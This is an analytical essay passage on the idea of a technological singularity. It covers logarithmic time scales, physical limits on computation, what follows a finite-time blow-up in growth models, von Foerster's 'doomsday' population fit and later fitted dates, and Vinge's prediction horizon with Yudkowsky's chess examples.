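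The British astrophysicist E. A. Milne worked with two time scales in the 1930s. On one, the universe began a finite time ago. The other is the logarithm of the first, and on it the universe has always existed. A clock on the logarithmic scale ticks once each time the age of the universe grows tenfold. It has ticked fewer than 18 times since the universe was one second old, but it ticked 43 times between 10^−43 seconds and one second, and there is no first tick. *Cosmology and the Origin of the Universe* (2017) compares the big bang on this scale to absolute zero, which one can approach but never reach. In 1969 the American physicist Charles Misner proposed that the universe is in effect infinitely old, because in his model infinitely many things happened between the big bang and any later time. Near the beginning, the universe in his model kept changing shape, stretching in some directions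 while shrinking in another, and there was no first oscillation.

Milne's scale is easy to imitate with a clock that reads 0 at eleven o'clock on New Year's Eve and moves on by one whenever the time left until midnight halves. It reads 1 at half past eleven, 2 at a quarter to twelve and about 12 with one second to go. It never reaches midnight, so on this clock the new year is infinitely far away, but people still get there. A clock like this can make any date infinitely distant, so a clock that never reaches the singularity doesn't show whether people will.

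One might answer that a proper clock has to be a physical process. *Physical Time and Human Time* applies this standard to conformal time, a rescaled time that cosmologists use for convenience in calculations, and calls it misleading because no physical clock measures it. The New Year's clock also fails the standard unless somebody builds one, because it is only a formula. The insiders' clock meets the standard because their thoughts are physical events, and if infinitely many thoughts took place before the date, that would be a fact about the world. Misner's oscillations meet it for the same reason.

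The physicist Frank Tipler went furthest in treating such a clock as the real one. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he expected the universe to collapse and life to survive to the very end, with knowledge growing to infinity. A clock that ticked whenever light crossed the shrinking universe would tick infinitely often before the final moment, the Omega Point. He regarded this "experiential time" as the most suitable physical time near the end. The wait is still finite by ordinary clocks. *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model as a Theory of Everything* (2007), also by Tipler, says the universe ends "after a finite proper time", which is the time measured by a clock that an observer carries.

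Tipler's universe has no "after" because every possible path through its spacetime runs into the final singularity, leaving no one outside for whom time continues. The infinite amount of thinking is not the reason. An AI that speeds up in a data centre does not end time for everyone else. If Misner was right about our universe, people today live after an infinite series of events, so such a series can have an "after".

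People who say that the singularity is infinitely far away would have to show that subjective time gives the true distance to it, and nothing in the speed-doubling case shows this. *Neo-Lorentzian Relativity and the Beginning of the Universe* (2021) raises a similar objection to philosophers who believe in a single absolute time and conclude that the universe had a beginning. According to the paper, they would first have to show which way of labelling moments corresponds to absolute time, and then that the past is finite on that labelling. It finds that they have not managed the first.

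It seems better to separate the facts from the convention. One could discover how many thoughts the insiders have before a certain date, and how many times the Earth turns. Milne thought that atoms might keep one of his times and planets the other, and measurements can show whether two kinds of clock drift apart. Which count to call "the distance" is a convention, and the sensible choice depends on the purpose. An insider deciding whether to start a long project would count subjective years, while a human deciding whether to take out a thirty-year mortgage would use the calendar. Neither choice changes which events happen. At most, the infinite distance shows that no insider reaches the singularity after a finite number of subjective years. Counting the years before the limit can't settle whether anything follows it inside the process.

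### Physical limits on computing speed

The argument assumes that speed can keep doubling. Chalmers and Hutter both expect physical limits to prevent this. If there is a maximum speed, the time insiders experience before the date is also finite.

The most basic limit comes from quantum mechanics. According to the Margolus-Levitin theorem, which *Physical Version of Singularity Resolution in the Observable Universe* (2016) uses to count the computations possible since the big bang, an elementary operation takes at least

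πħ / 2E,

where E is the available energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a computer that could put the entire mass-energy of one kilogram to work, this comes to about 2 × 10^−51 seconds, or roughly 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Hutter cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second for a human brain. Starting from the higher figure, the computer could double its speed about 115 times before it reached the limit. This is generous to the machine, because a single arithmetical operation of the kind in the brain estimate would take many elementary ones.

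Those 115 doublings take 230 subjective years. After that the insiders think at a constant speed, and the clock time left before the fourth anniversary gives them four more subjective years, so they reach it after about 234. Any maximum speed gives a finite distance of two subjective years for each doubling, plus four. If progress stopped at a billionfold speed-up, the distance would be 64 years. The insiders would then continue past the anniversary, and at the quantum limit they would live through some 10^27 subjective years in the following second.

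Other limits would probably apply much sooner. The speed of light restricts how large a fast mind can be. At a millionfold speed-up, light covers 300 metres in a subjective second, about the speed of a jet airliner. At a billionfold it covers 30 centimetres. Cannell argues that the core of such a mind would have to fit into a desktop computer, because parts further apart would exchange signals too slowly to work as a single mind. In Yudkowsky's series, the time left after 59 doublings is too short for light to cross a machine ten centimetres wide. By then the insiders have experienced 118 subjective years of a future that was supposed to be endless for them.

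Energy is a further, more disputed constraint. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports an argument that no finite system can carry out infinitely many computations with finite energy, because erasing information is irreversible and so uses energy. Cannell replied to his critics on LessWrong that reversible computers, which can run every step backwards, have no minimum energy requirement, so a couple of watts could support any amount of computation. One commenter objected that a reversible computer needs a fresh supply of random bits to absorb outside input, and that it would eventually use up its stock and need more memory. Even if Cannell is right about energy, an infinite future doesn't follow, because the quantum limit also restricts the speed of reversible operations. With a fixed amount of energy, the number of operations before any given date is finite.

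Tipler avoids the quantum limit by making the available energy unlimited. Gravitational energy is negative, and as his universe collapses, this energy falls towards minus infinity, which leaves ever more positive energy for life to use. The shortest possible operation then gets shorter without end. But his scheme works only if the universe collapses, and in 1998 astronomers discovered that its expansion is speeding up. Tipler treated the acceleration as a passing phase. Even if he was right, his source of energy would be available only in the last moments of the universe, so it can't help an AI whose speed is supposed to become infinite four years after it reaches human level.

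## What comes after the date at which a model reaches infinity

If a model of AI progress reaches infinity on a certain date, later dates will still come. The claim that nothing comes after a finite-time singularity could therefore mean several things. It could mean that time itself ends, as in Tipler's collapsing universe, but an AI's speed-up would not end time. It could also mean that the model has no value for later dates, or that everything before the date, even if we knew it completely, would not determine what follows.

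### Thomson's lamp

In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson imagined a reading lamp with a single button that switches it between on and off. The lamp is off at first. Somebody presses the button once in the first minute, once in the next half-minute, once in the quarter-minute after that, and so on, so that infinitely many presses fit into two minutes. Is the lamp on or off when the two minutes are up?

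Thomson argued that after infinitely many presses the lamp can't be on, because each time it came on, another press turned it off. It can't be off either, because the person did turn it on, and never turned it off without turning it on again. Since a lamp has to be one or the other, he concluded that nobody could complete infinitely many presses.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf found the mistake in 1962. Thomson's description covers only the presses, which all happen before the two minutes are up. It implies that the lamp never settles into one state before then, but it doesn't determine the lamp's state at two minutes, because both on and off are consistent with every press. Thomson later accepted the criticism.

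Infinitely many steps therefore don't rule out a moment after them, but describing that moment requires a further assumption. Suppose that a bouncing ball controls the lamp by closing a circuit whenever it touches a metal plate, and that each bounce lasts half as long as the one before. The ball also makes infinitely many contacts in a finite time, but the lamp ends up on because the ball comes to rest on the plate. This assumes that the ball doesn't jump somewhere else at the moment the bouncing ends.

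That assumption doesn't help with a quantity that becomes infinite. The ball's positions approach the plate, whereas capability in a hyperbolic model grows past every finite level without approaching a limit. We might still use the assumption to predict other things about the machines. For instance, if their location hardly changes in the last second, we can expect to find them in the same place afterwards.

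### Continuing the formula past the date

Many formulas have values after the date at which they become infinite, but those values are not necessarily a forecast. The three formulas in the table all become infinite at t = 1. Before then, each follows the power-law equation for self-improvement, with exponents of 2, 1.5 and 3 from left to right.

| t | 1/(1 − t) | 1/(1 − t)² | 1/√(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
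| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 | no value | no value | no value |
| 1.01 | −100 | 10,000 | no real value |
| 1.1 | −10 | 100 | no real value |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | no real value |

Read literally, the left-hand formula predicts that capability drops below zero after the singularity and then slowly rises towards zero. The middle one predicts a decline that mirrors the rise. The right-hand one gives no value, because a negative number has no real square root. The three models differ only in how strongly AI's capability feeds back into its own improvement, and nobody would expect that to determine whether intelligence turns negative or declines as a mirror image of its rise.

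If people contribute a steady amount of work alongside the machines, the equation can become dA/dt = 1 + A². If A starts at zero, the solution is tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.57. At t = 1.6 it is about −34. It then rises through zero at 3.14 and becomes infinite again at 4.71, and the cycle repeats every 3.14 units.

The continued formula is not a forecast. A growth equation uses the current level of capability to determine its current growth rate, and so its level a moment later. At the date there is no level to start from, so the equation allows capability to restart at any level. With the exponent 2, capability could be 5 just after t = 1 and become infinite again at t = 1.2, or it could be zero and stay there. Both histories satisfy the equation at every moment except t = 1. The middle formula in the table fails to satisfy its equation even after t = 1, because the equation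 requires capability to rise and the formula makes it fall.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fit continuous and step-by-step models to the same data. In their continuous model of world population, growth is proportional to the square of the number of people, and the number becomes infinite in about 2084. If the same rule adds people once a year, the model gives about 170 billion people in 2084 and a finite number in every later year. They consider step-by-step models closer to real systems and conclude that they can forecast growth beyond the supposed singularity.

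This is right for steps of a fixed length, but not for one of their own examples, a list of 27 milestones from the first stars to the internet. The continuous version of that model has its singularity in about 2058. The stepwise version puts the next milestone in 2045 and another in 2065, which they take as evidence that the idea of a singularity no longer applies. But in their stepwise model each wait is about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the waits last 45 years, then 30, 20, 13 and so on. Counted from 1970, all the waits together come to about 133 years, so infinitely many milestones would occur before about 2103, and the stepwise version still has a singularity, 45 years later than the continuous one.

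### When the infinity belongs to the measure

Sometimes the infinity comes from how people measure something, and what follows can be ordinary. In Hutter's example, a chess program is scored as 1/(1 − skill), where a skill of 1 is perfect play. When the program reaches that skill, its score becomes infinite, but afterwards it just continues to play perfectly.

The stretched scale may sometimes be the right one. Hutter helped develop a general measure of intelligence that also runs from 0 to 1. The top score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run. He suggests that in a society of agents close to that limit, a tiny difference in score might decide who survives or holds power, just as split seconds decide races. A scale that magnifies small differences near the top would then be useful, though reaching infinity on it would still mean a finite improvement.

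Ord gives an example from engineering, the mean time between failures, which is the average time a system works before it fails. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks. At 99.9% it fails about once in 1,000, and at 100% it never fails, so the measure is infinite. If reliability rises in a straight line to 100% on some date, the mean time between failures follows a hyperbola with its asymptote on that date. Few systems ever become perfectly reliable, but there is nothing paradoxical about one that does, and it continues to work without failing after that date.

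This matters for the time horizon, a measure that people often use to track AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, bases it on how long tasks would take a skilled person and whether an AI can do them. Ord considers it somewhat like a mean time between failures. An AI with an infinite time horizon would do tasks of the tested kind, mostly routine professional work on a computer, with perfect reliability at any length. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and a different AI might do much harder tasks with less computing power. AI could therefore pass a literal singularity in this measure while people remained better at some kinds of thinking.

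In physics, a coordinate singularity is an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure. Longitude has one at the North Pole. A walker who passes within a metre of the pole sweeps through nearly 180 degrees of longitude in a few steps. At the pole itself longitude has no value, yet the ice there is like the ice around it. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes this singularity but not the one at the centre.

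Ord recommends the same distinction for AI, but it is harder to apply there because one can always find a scale on which an infinity disappears. If computing speed follows 1/(1 − t), the time needed for one calculation is 1 − t, which falls in a straight line and has no singularity. The singularity still isn't harmless, because the line reaches zero at t = 1 and then goes negative, and a calculation can't take negative time.

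In relativity, the tidal forces on a falling body help to settle whether an infinity is physical or only a result of the coordinates, because those forces don't depend on the choice of coordinates. AI research has no agreed equivalent test. The best substitute is probably to ask whether the system could actually reach the state the model predicts for that date. A chess program could play perfectly, and a machine could get every answer right, but no machine could calculate in zero time.

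### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

The best-known fitted date has just passed. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students published a paper in the journal *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". In it, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a growth equation to estimates of world population. There were 24 estimates, for dates between the year 0 and 1958, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, and the best fit made the rate of growth roughly proportional to the square of the population. The resulting formula was

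N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t the year. It becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The table compares it with real population. Most of the real figures are from Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and the one for 2020 is from Bellina and colleagues.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
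|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | about 0.3 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Real population stayed slightly ahead of the curve for more than thirty years after the paper, and Willms points out that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The formula fits early populations much less well, giving about a third of the usual estimate for the year 0. Extended further back, it gives a population of one nearly 200 billion years ago, which is more than ten times the age of the universe.

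The growth rate of world population fell below the formula's rate before the population itself fell below the formula's figure. According to Johansen and Sornette, population grew fastest in 1970, at 2.1% a year, when the formula required only 1.7%. The rate the formula requires then keeps rising, to 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020, but real growth slowed. Population took 13 years to go from 4 to 5 billion and 12 years to go from 5 to 6 billion, or about 1.7% and then 1.5% a year. Because population was ahead of the formula in 1970, it didn't fall behind until the mid-1990s.

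The reason, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in an interview in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), is that the model did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That choice broke a feedback loop that seems to have driven growth for most of history. Hart (2026) explains in *News just in* that people, unlike bacteria in a dish, can think of ways to support a larger population. A larger population contains more inventors, and their inventions support more people. The loop works only as long as extra production leads to a larger population. Once families got smaller, more of that production went toward raising incomes.

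Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown as the cancellation of a singularity. He adds that AI could restart the process, because it might turn money into researchers without anybody having more children. The old formula couldn't predict the new date, though, because its constants describe how fast human populations grew.

Cohen also points out that the date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years, and that the authors chose 13 November because it was von Foerster's birthday. The forecast fails even at the late end of that range, about May 2032. With the asymptote there and the rest of the formula unchanged, the population on 13 November 2026 would have been about 33 billion, but it was a little over 8 billion.

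Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Time magazine reported in 1960 that he did not really believe it would, and *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) cites the original paper's discussion of a "people-stat", a control that would keep population within bounds as a thermostat does with temperature. His warning that our descendants "will be squeezed to death" was partly for effect, and it caused a sensation in newspapers around the world, according to *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026). But the formula does imply that kind of crowding, since it gives about 62 trillion people on the day before the singularity, with about 2.4 square metres of land each.

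People are now living after the date of a finite-time singularity in a serious, published model that worked well for decades. The formula has no real-number value for any date since 13 November, because it would need the hundredth root of a negative number. We can't infer anything from this about the world in December 2026, which demographers can describe well with other models.

### Other fitted dates

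In 2001, Johansen and Sornette reanalyzed the population data and added world economic output and stock prices. Their headline date, 2052 plus or minus 10 years, depends on adding to the curve oscillations that get faster as the date approaches. A simple power law put the population singularity in 2078. With the oscillations, the best fit gave 2056 and the second best 2079. When they dropped some of the earliest or latest data, most fits stayed within the stated range, but the fit to data ending in 1970 clearly disagreed with the others.

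Their fit to the Dow Jones share index, which gave 2053, has a different kind of singularity. On that date the fitted index is still finite but its slope becomes infinite, like the slope of a square root at zero. The fit implied that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed, and argued that this fits their view because real singularities are always rounded off. Their example is a coin spinning on a table. In the ideal theory, the coin rotates faster and faster, infinitely many times, before it comes to rest at a definite moment. Friction and air resistance cut this process short for a real coin, but it still stops abruptly. They therefore read the peak of 1970 as a sign that humanity had entered the transition some 80 years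 before the critical date, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

The coin is a good example of an "after", since everybody knows it ends up lying flat. The argument is weaker as a defence of the date, because if faster growth and slower growth both count as signs of an approaching singularity, it is hard to see what population could do that would count against one. The fit also doesn't show what the new regime would be like, and their scenarios for it come from thinking about resources, politics and technology. These range from a severe recession to a society that values knowledge over material wealth. In another, humanity colonizes other planets and heads for a new finite-time singularity, probably centuries later.

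In 2026 Pedersen applied the method to AI in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post. He fitted a hyperbola to five measures: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that the AI assistant Copilot writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. He found that the date that best fits all five is always infinitely far away, because a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the very distant future looks like a straight line over the period of the data. A computer search for the best date therefore returns the last one it is allowed to try.

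Pedersen therefore looked for measures that fit some finite date better than any later one. Only the count of papers did. It gave a Tuesday in 2034, which he turned into a countdown with millisecond precision. He acknowledges that the Copilot series has only two data points, which a hyperbola of this kind can fit exactly. He also corrected three wrong test scores after a reader noticed them, but the date did not change because the scores had no influence on it. He doesn't expect infinitely many papers either, and concludes that the accelerating quantity is human excitement about AI.

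He also concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate, which his data can't support. A test score can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off however capable the models become. And he took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

The fitted dates are easiest to judge side by side.

| Fit | Quantity | Date of infinity |
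|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population | 2026, ± 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | World population | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | World population | 2056 or 2079 |
| Bellina and colleagues | World population | 2084, ± 0.6 years |
| Bellina and colleagues | World economic output | 2048, ± 0.4 years |
| Bellina and colleagues | Rate of milestones since the first stars | 2058, ± 18 years |
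| Bellina and colleagues | Rate of major transitions since the origin of life | 2016, ± 3 years |
| *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* | Papers about emergent behaviour in AI | 2034 |

The dates for world population alone span 58 years. Bellina and colleagues consider it almost impossible to estimate such a date reliably, mainly because the estimate depends so strongly on where the data end. In an illustration they repeat from the 1960 paper, Charlemagne, with the data available in 800, would have expected the population singularity about 300 years later, while Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, would have expected it in about 30. One of the dates Bellina and colleagues estimated, 2016, had passed before they published it.

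The stated errors, such as 0.6 years for world population, can mislead because they measure how closely the data follow the curve, assuming that the curve is right. Bellina and colleagues required their curve to pass through the population of 2020, and it predicts an increase of about 120 million people in the following year. The actual increase averaged 75 million a year up to 2023. The researchers describe this as agreement, but the predicted increase is 60% too high only a few years after the data end.

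On a hyperbola of this kind, the time left before the singularity is 1 divided by the current growth rate. By this rough calculation, the singularity was about 48 years away in 1970, which put it in 2018. At the growth rate of the early 2020s, it is about 104 years away, which puts it around 2125. The date is fixed for any one hyperbola, but if growth keeps slowing and people keep refitting the curve, the date moves later by more than a year each year.

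### Ceilings and phases

Ord expects a model of self-improving AI to fail in a similar way, because something the equation leaves out becomes important before the date. The most familiar possibility is a ceiling on capability, and he lists several. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Energy within the solar system is limited because it contains only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars. Silicon chips, neural networks and training data might each reach their own limits well below the physical ones, and some intelligence explosions might stall because of faults in the AI that started them.

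Subtracting a second term, A⁴/10^12, from the hyperbola's growth rate of A² gives capability a ceiling. The term is negligible at first, but it stops growth completely when A reaches a million. Starting from 1, capability stays within about 1% of the pure hyperbola until it reaches 100,000. At t = 1, when the hyperbola would be infinite, capability is about 834,000, and it then approaches a million. If one unit of time is ten years, the climb from 500,000 to 990,000 takes about 16 minutes. The pure hyperbola is therefore very accurate for almost all of the rise, but it can't be used to predict what happens afterwards.

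Ord combines such a ceiling with the minimum length he expects for each round of improvement, and describes an explosion in several phases. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth is super-exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at first. Growth then slows, and capability levels off near its ceiling.

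Suppose, for illustration, that each round of improvement raises capability by 10%, the first round takes 100 days, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. With no limit on how short a round can be, infinitely many rounds fit into 1,000 days, so capability becomes infinite on day 1,000, the date of the "singularity". If no round can take less than a day, the rounds reach that minimum after about 990 days, when capability has risen 66-fold. By day 1,000, it has risen 156-fold. It then keeps growing by 10% a day and takes about three more months to reach a million times its starting level, if the ceiling on capability is higher than that.

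In this example the date falls in the middle of the fast exponential phase, and nothing special happens on it. Most of the growth comes afterwards, so change "after the singularity" would at first be faster than before, and then slow down. If the ceiling were only 100 times the starting level, the slowdown would come before day 1,000. The machines' final capability depends on which ceiling they reach. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion stops only at the limits of intelligence itself, because an AI that stopped at the limits of its chips or training data could be far from all-knowing, and might still be poor at skills that nobody had found a way to train.

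## The singularity as a limit on prediction

If the singularity is defined as a prediction horizon, it can occur without anything becoming infinite, but we can date it only after specifying who is making the predictions.

### Whose horizon, and about what

In his comment for the debate that Hanson organized in 1998, Alexander Chislenko wrote that every prediction has "some observer estimating values of selected system parameters for a certain ...". The prediction horizon can then be defined as the furthest time ahead at which a given observer can still answer a given question to a given standard of accuracy.

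How far ahead we can predict a game of pinball depends on how precisely we measure the ball's position and what we want to know. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that each bounce off a disk makes the uncertainty about the ball's position about 5 times larger. If we know the position to within the size of an atom, the uncertainty is as large as the disks after 12 bounces, and we can't predict where the ball will go next. If we know it only to the nearest millimetre, this happens after about two bounces, so measuring ten million times more finely lets us predict only ten more bounces. Nobody can measure the ball more finely than an atom, so extra intelligence would not extend this limit. But almost anyone can predict before the game starts that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom.

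Chislenko's own term, "Concept Horizon", also implies "a multitude of possible points of entry, and an ever-elusive position". He thought that nobody had a good model of how technology and society were developing together, so for most people the singularity had already arrived, and further change would leave them about as confused as before. Large research organizations might build better models and see further than anyone had until then. If he is right, the date of the singularity depends on how far ahead a particular person or organization can see, so there is no single date for all of humanity.

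The singularity is hard to locate in time because the observer moves forward too. A blog post, *The event horizon is near*, compares this to falling into a black hole, where the horizon always appears to be further down. Lorrey described the same receding horizon, and Vinge partly accepted the idea.

The date of a horizon is today's date plus the number of years the observer can see ahead. If I can always see ten years ahead, the date moves on by a year every year. If I learn to see further, it moves faster. It stands still only if my view shortens by a year every year.

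### Why the singularity always looks near

Kelly's "always near" argument in The Technium describes this kind of moving horizon. He imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the graph in 1800 and finding the singularity in his own time, although Franklin actually died in 1790.

Kelly's main example is Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", on which major events since the distant past form a straight line toward the present. The line stopped 30 years short of the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to his own day, the chart seemed to show the singularity happening now. Exponential growth, which Kelly blames for this, can't be the explanation, because both axes of the chart are logarithmic and exponential growth gives a straight line only when just one of them is. The straight line on this chart means that the gaps between events shrink roughly in proportion to the time left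 before a fixed date, which is how events bunch up under hyperbolic growth.

The fixed date is the present because the chart counts years back from the present. Moving the starting point by 200 years changes the position of an event a million years ago by 0.02%. Franklin's early points would therefore have lain on almost the same line, with 1800 as the fixed date. We could tell which date is right only from recent events, and people disagree most about which of those to include. So Kelly is right that the chart can't date the singularity, though not for the reason he gives.

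Chislenko suggested another reason why each generation feels that it is on the brink of radical change. People pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the most exciting trend of the day. They watched population until its growth slowed, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to the explosive growth of that one trend.

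Kelly says the singularity is near at every point "as long as you are in exponential growth". His argument fails for hyperbolic growth, and the two kinds of growth also give different prediction horizons. Suppose an observer whose abilities never change can foresee the world only until computers are ten times as powerful as they are today. The table compares exponential growth, in which computer power doubles every three years, with hyperbolic growth, in which it becomes infinite in year 100.

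| Year now | Horizon under exponential growth | Horizon under hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 10 | Year 90 |
| 90 | Year 100 | Year 99 |
| 99 | Year 109 | Year 99.9 |
| 99.9 | Year 109.9 | Year 99.99 |

Under exponential growth, the horizon moves away as fast as the observer approaches it. Under hyperbolic growth, it never passes year 100. An observer who could see as far as a hundredfold increase would start with a horizon in year 99 instead of year 90, but that horizon would never pass year 100 either. Observers with different abilities end up with the same horizon only in this case, and only if their abilities don't change over time. If growth levels off before year 100, as Ord expects, their horizons move past that date.

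When Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, he wrote in a note that people still believe they are in the middle of a singularity, and that he still considers it "an ongoing illusion". In his view, it will always seem about to happen, even if the shift point is already behind us.

That last remark allows for a possible shift point, as did the original essay. Kelly expected a real change in "the rules of the game" that people would be unable to perceive while it was happening. He imagines a group of cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are all talking, and the others don't understand him. Kelly says this scene could never have happened, because people can only see such a change afterwards. The technology writer Esther Dyson told him that it sounded like waking up. Kelly's argument is a good one against reading a date off a curve, and perhaps against a sharp boundary, but it gives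 no reason to doubt that there is an "after", since anyone who looks back on a change is living after it.

### The argument that nothing can be known

Vinge first encountered this limit on prediction as a writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped set up, quotes Vinge's account of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In his 1993 essay, Vinge said that more and more science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future".

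The claim that this wall hides everything rests on a short argument:

1. After the singularity, superhuman minds will shape events.
2. A lesser mind can't predict a greater one.
3. So people today can know nothing about what follows.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another commentator in 1998, questioned the first premise. He wrote that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, since they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superhuman machines took up a niche that people don't occupy, large parts of human life might remain as predictable as they are now.

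Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria. He added that people might take a superhuman mind for one more force of nature, or that such minds might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he pointed out that some "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck on Earth with us. Nielsen's point limits the argument's scope, but it doesn't help much to predict the parts of life that superhuman minds do affect, which could be most of them.

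Yampolskiy (2019) gives a proof of sorts for the second premise in *Unpredictability of AI*. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. He argues that if a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The proof that a lesser mind can't predict everything a greater one does is not enough to show that we can know nothing. It concerns exact and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy says it doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance. It also doesn't rule out predicting some actions exactly. For example, anyone who knows the rules can predict a chess champion's next move when only one move is legal. According to Arbital, the principle may fail altogether in a game so simple that people already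 know the best play. To conclude that we can know nothing, one must also assume that whoever can't predict the actions can't predict their results.

### What a chess novice can predict

A chess example shows that this assumption is false. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a weak player watches Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play an ordinary grandmaster called Mr. G. The weak player can't tell their styles apart and can only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he can find, so in any given position he makes the same guess for both. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. He can predict the outcome without being able to predict any of the moves that lead to it, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and believes that he is good at it.

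In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is very confident that it will arrive at the airport.

Arbital illustrates this with two chess programs. The first is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Before each of its moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. If you have no idea how it will open, for example, you can give each of the 20 possible opening moves a probability of 5%. The second, an imaginary program called RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a decent chance against RandomBlue.

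You also react differently to surprising moves from the two programs. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it found something you missed, and you expect to do worse than you did before the move, whereas you would take the same move from RandomBlue as a blunder.

Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets more intelligent, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome. The entry explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. Yudkowsky's view had changed since his 1998 comment on Vinge, in which he answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

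One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that you can work out where the pinball will finish from the chances at each bounce, whereas to predict the result of Kasparov's game you also have to know that he wants to win. A third saw nothing mysterious in this and gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C, which lets you predict the temperature of a room for as long as you like, but not when the heating will come on. He seems right, because a system that corrects for whatever happens is easier to predict at its target than on the way there.

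The harder question is how far chess resembles the world after the singularity. The novice has three advantages that people might not have then.

If we don't know what a superhuman mind wants, we lose most, but not all, of our ability to predict where it will end up. In Arbital's example, if we found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for.

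The novice also knows that one player is much stronger. If Kasparov played somebody as good as himself, the novice could predict that the chess would be excellent, but not who would win. We might be similarly unable to predict the outcome in a world where many superhuman minds wanted incompatible things.

*Strong uncontainability* gives the example of somebody from the 10th century trying to predict how people in the 20th would cool their houses. He might sensibly propose diverting a stream through the living room, but he would never propose an air conditioner. Even if he saw an exact blueprint of one, he wouldn't expect it to work, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that he has never heard of. A superhuman mind could likewise use laws or facts that nobody has discovered yet.

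Someone in the 10th century could have predicted that people with much better technology would have cooler houses in summer, but not that they would need power stations to run the cooling machines. If we know what a capable mind is aiming at, we can predict roughly what it will achieve but very little about the side effects, which may matter more to the people who have to live with them.

### How much people could know

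Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. In a 1998 comment, Hanson replied that a large gap in intelligence does not by itself prevent understanding. Goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can and already have several sciences of the mind. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson thought our view of the future gradually "fades into a fog of possibilities", as it always has, rather than ending at an opaque wall.

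The programmer Hal Finney went further, arguing that even insects, which lack abstract thought, can correctly predict the few things about people that matter to them. A butterfly doesn't understand human society, but it treats people as large animals to avoid, which is a successful prediction, since many people try to catch butterflies.

Damien Sullivan argued in July 1998 that people can, in principle, follow any thought, because a person with pencil and paper and enough memory can carry out any computation that a machine can. In his words, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer."

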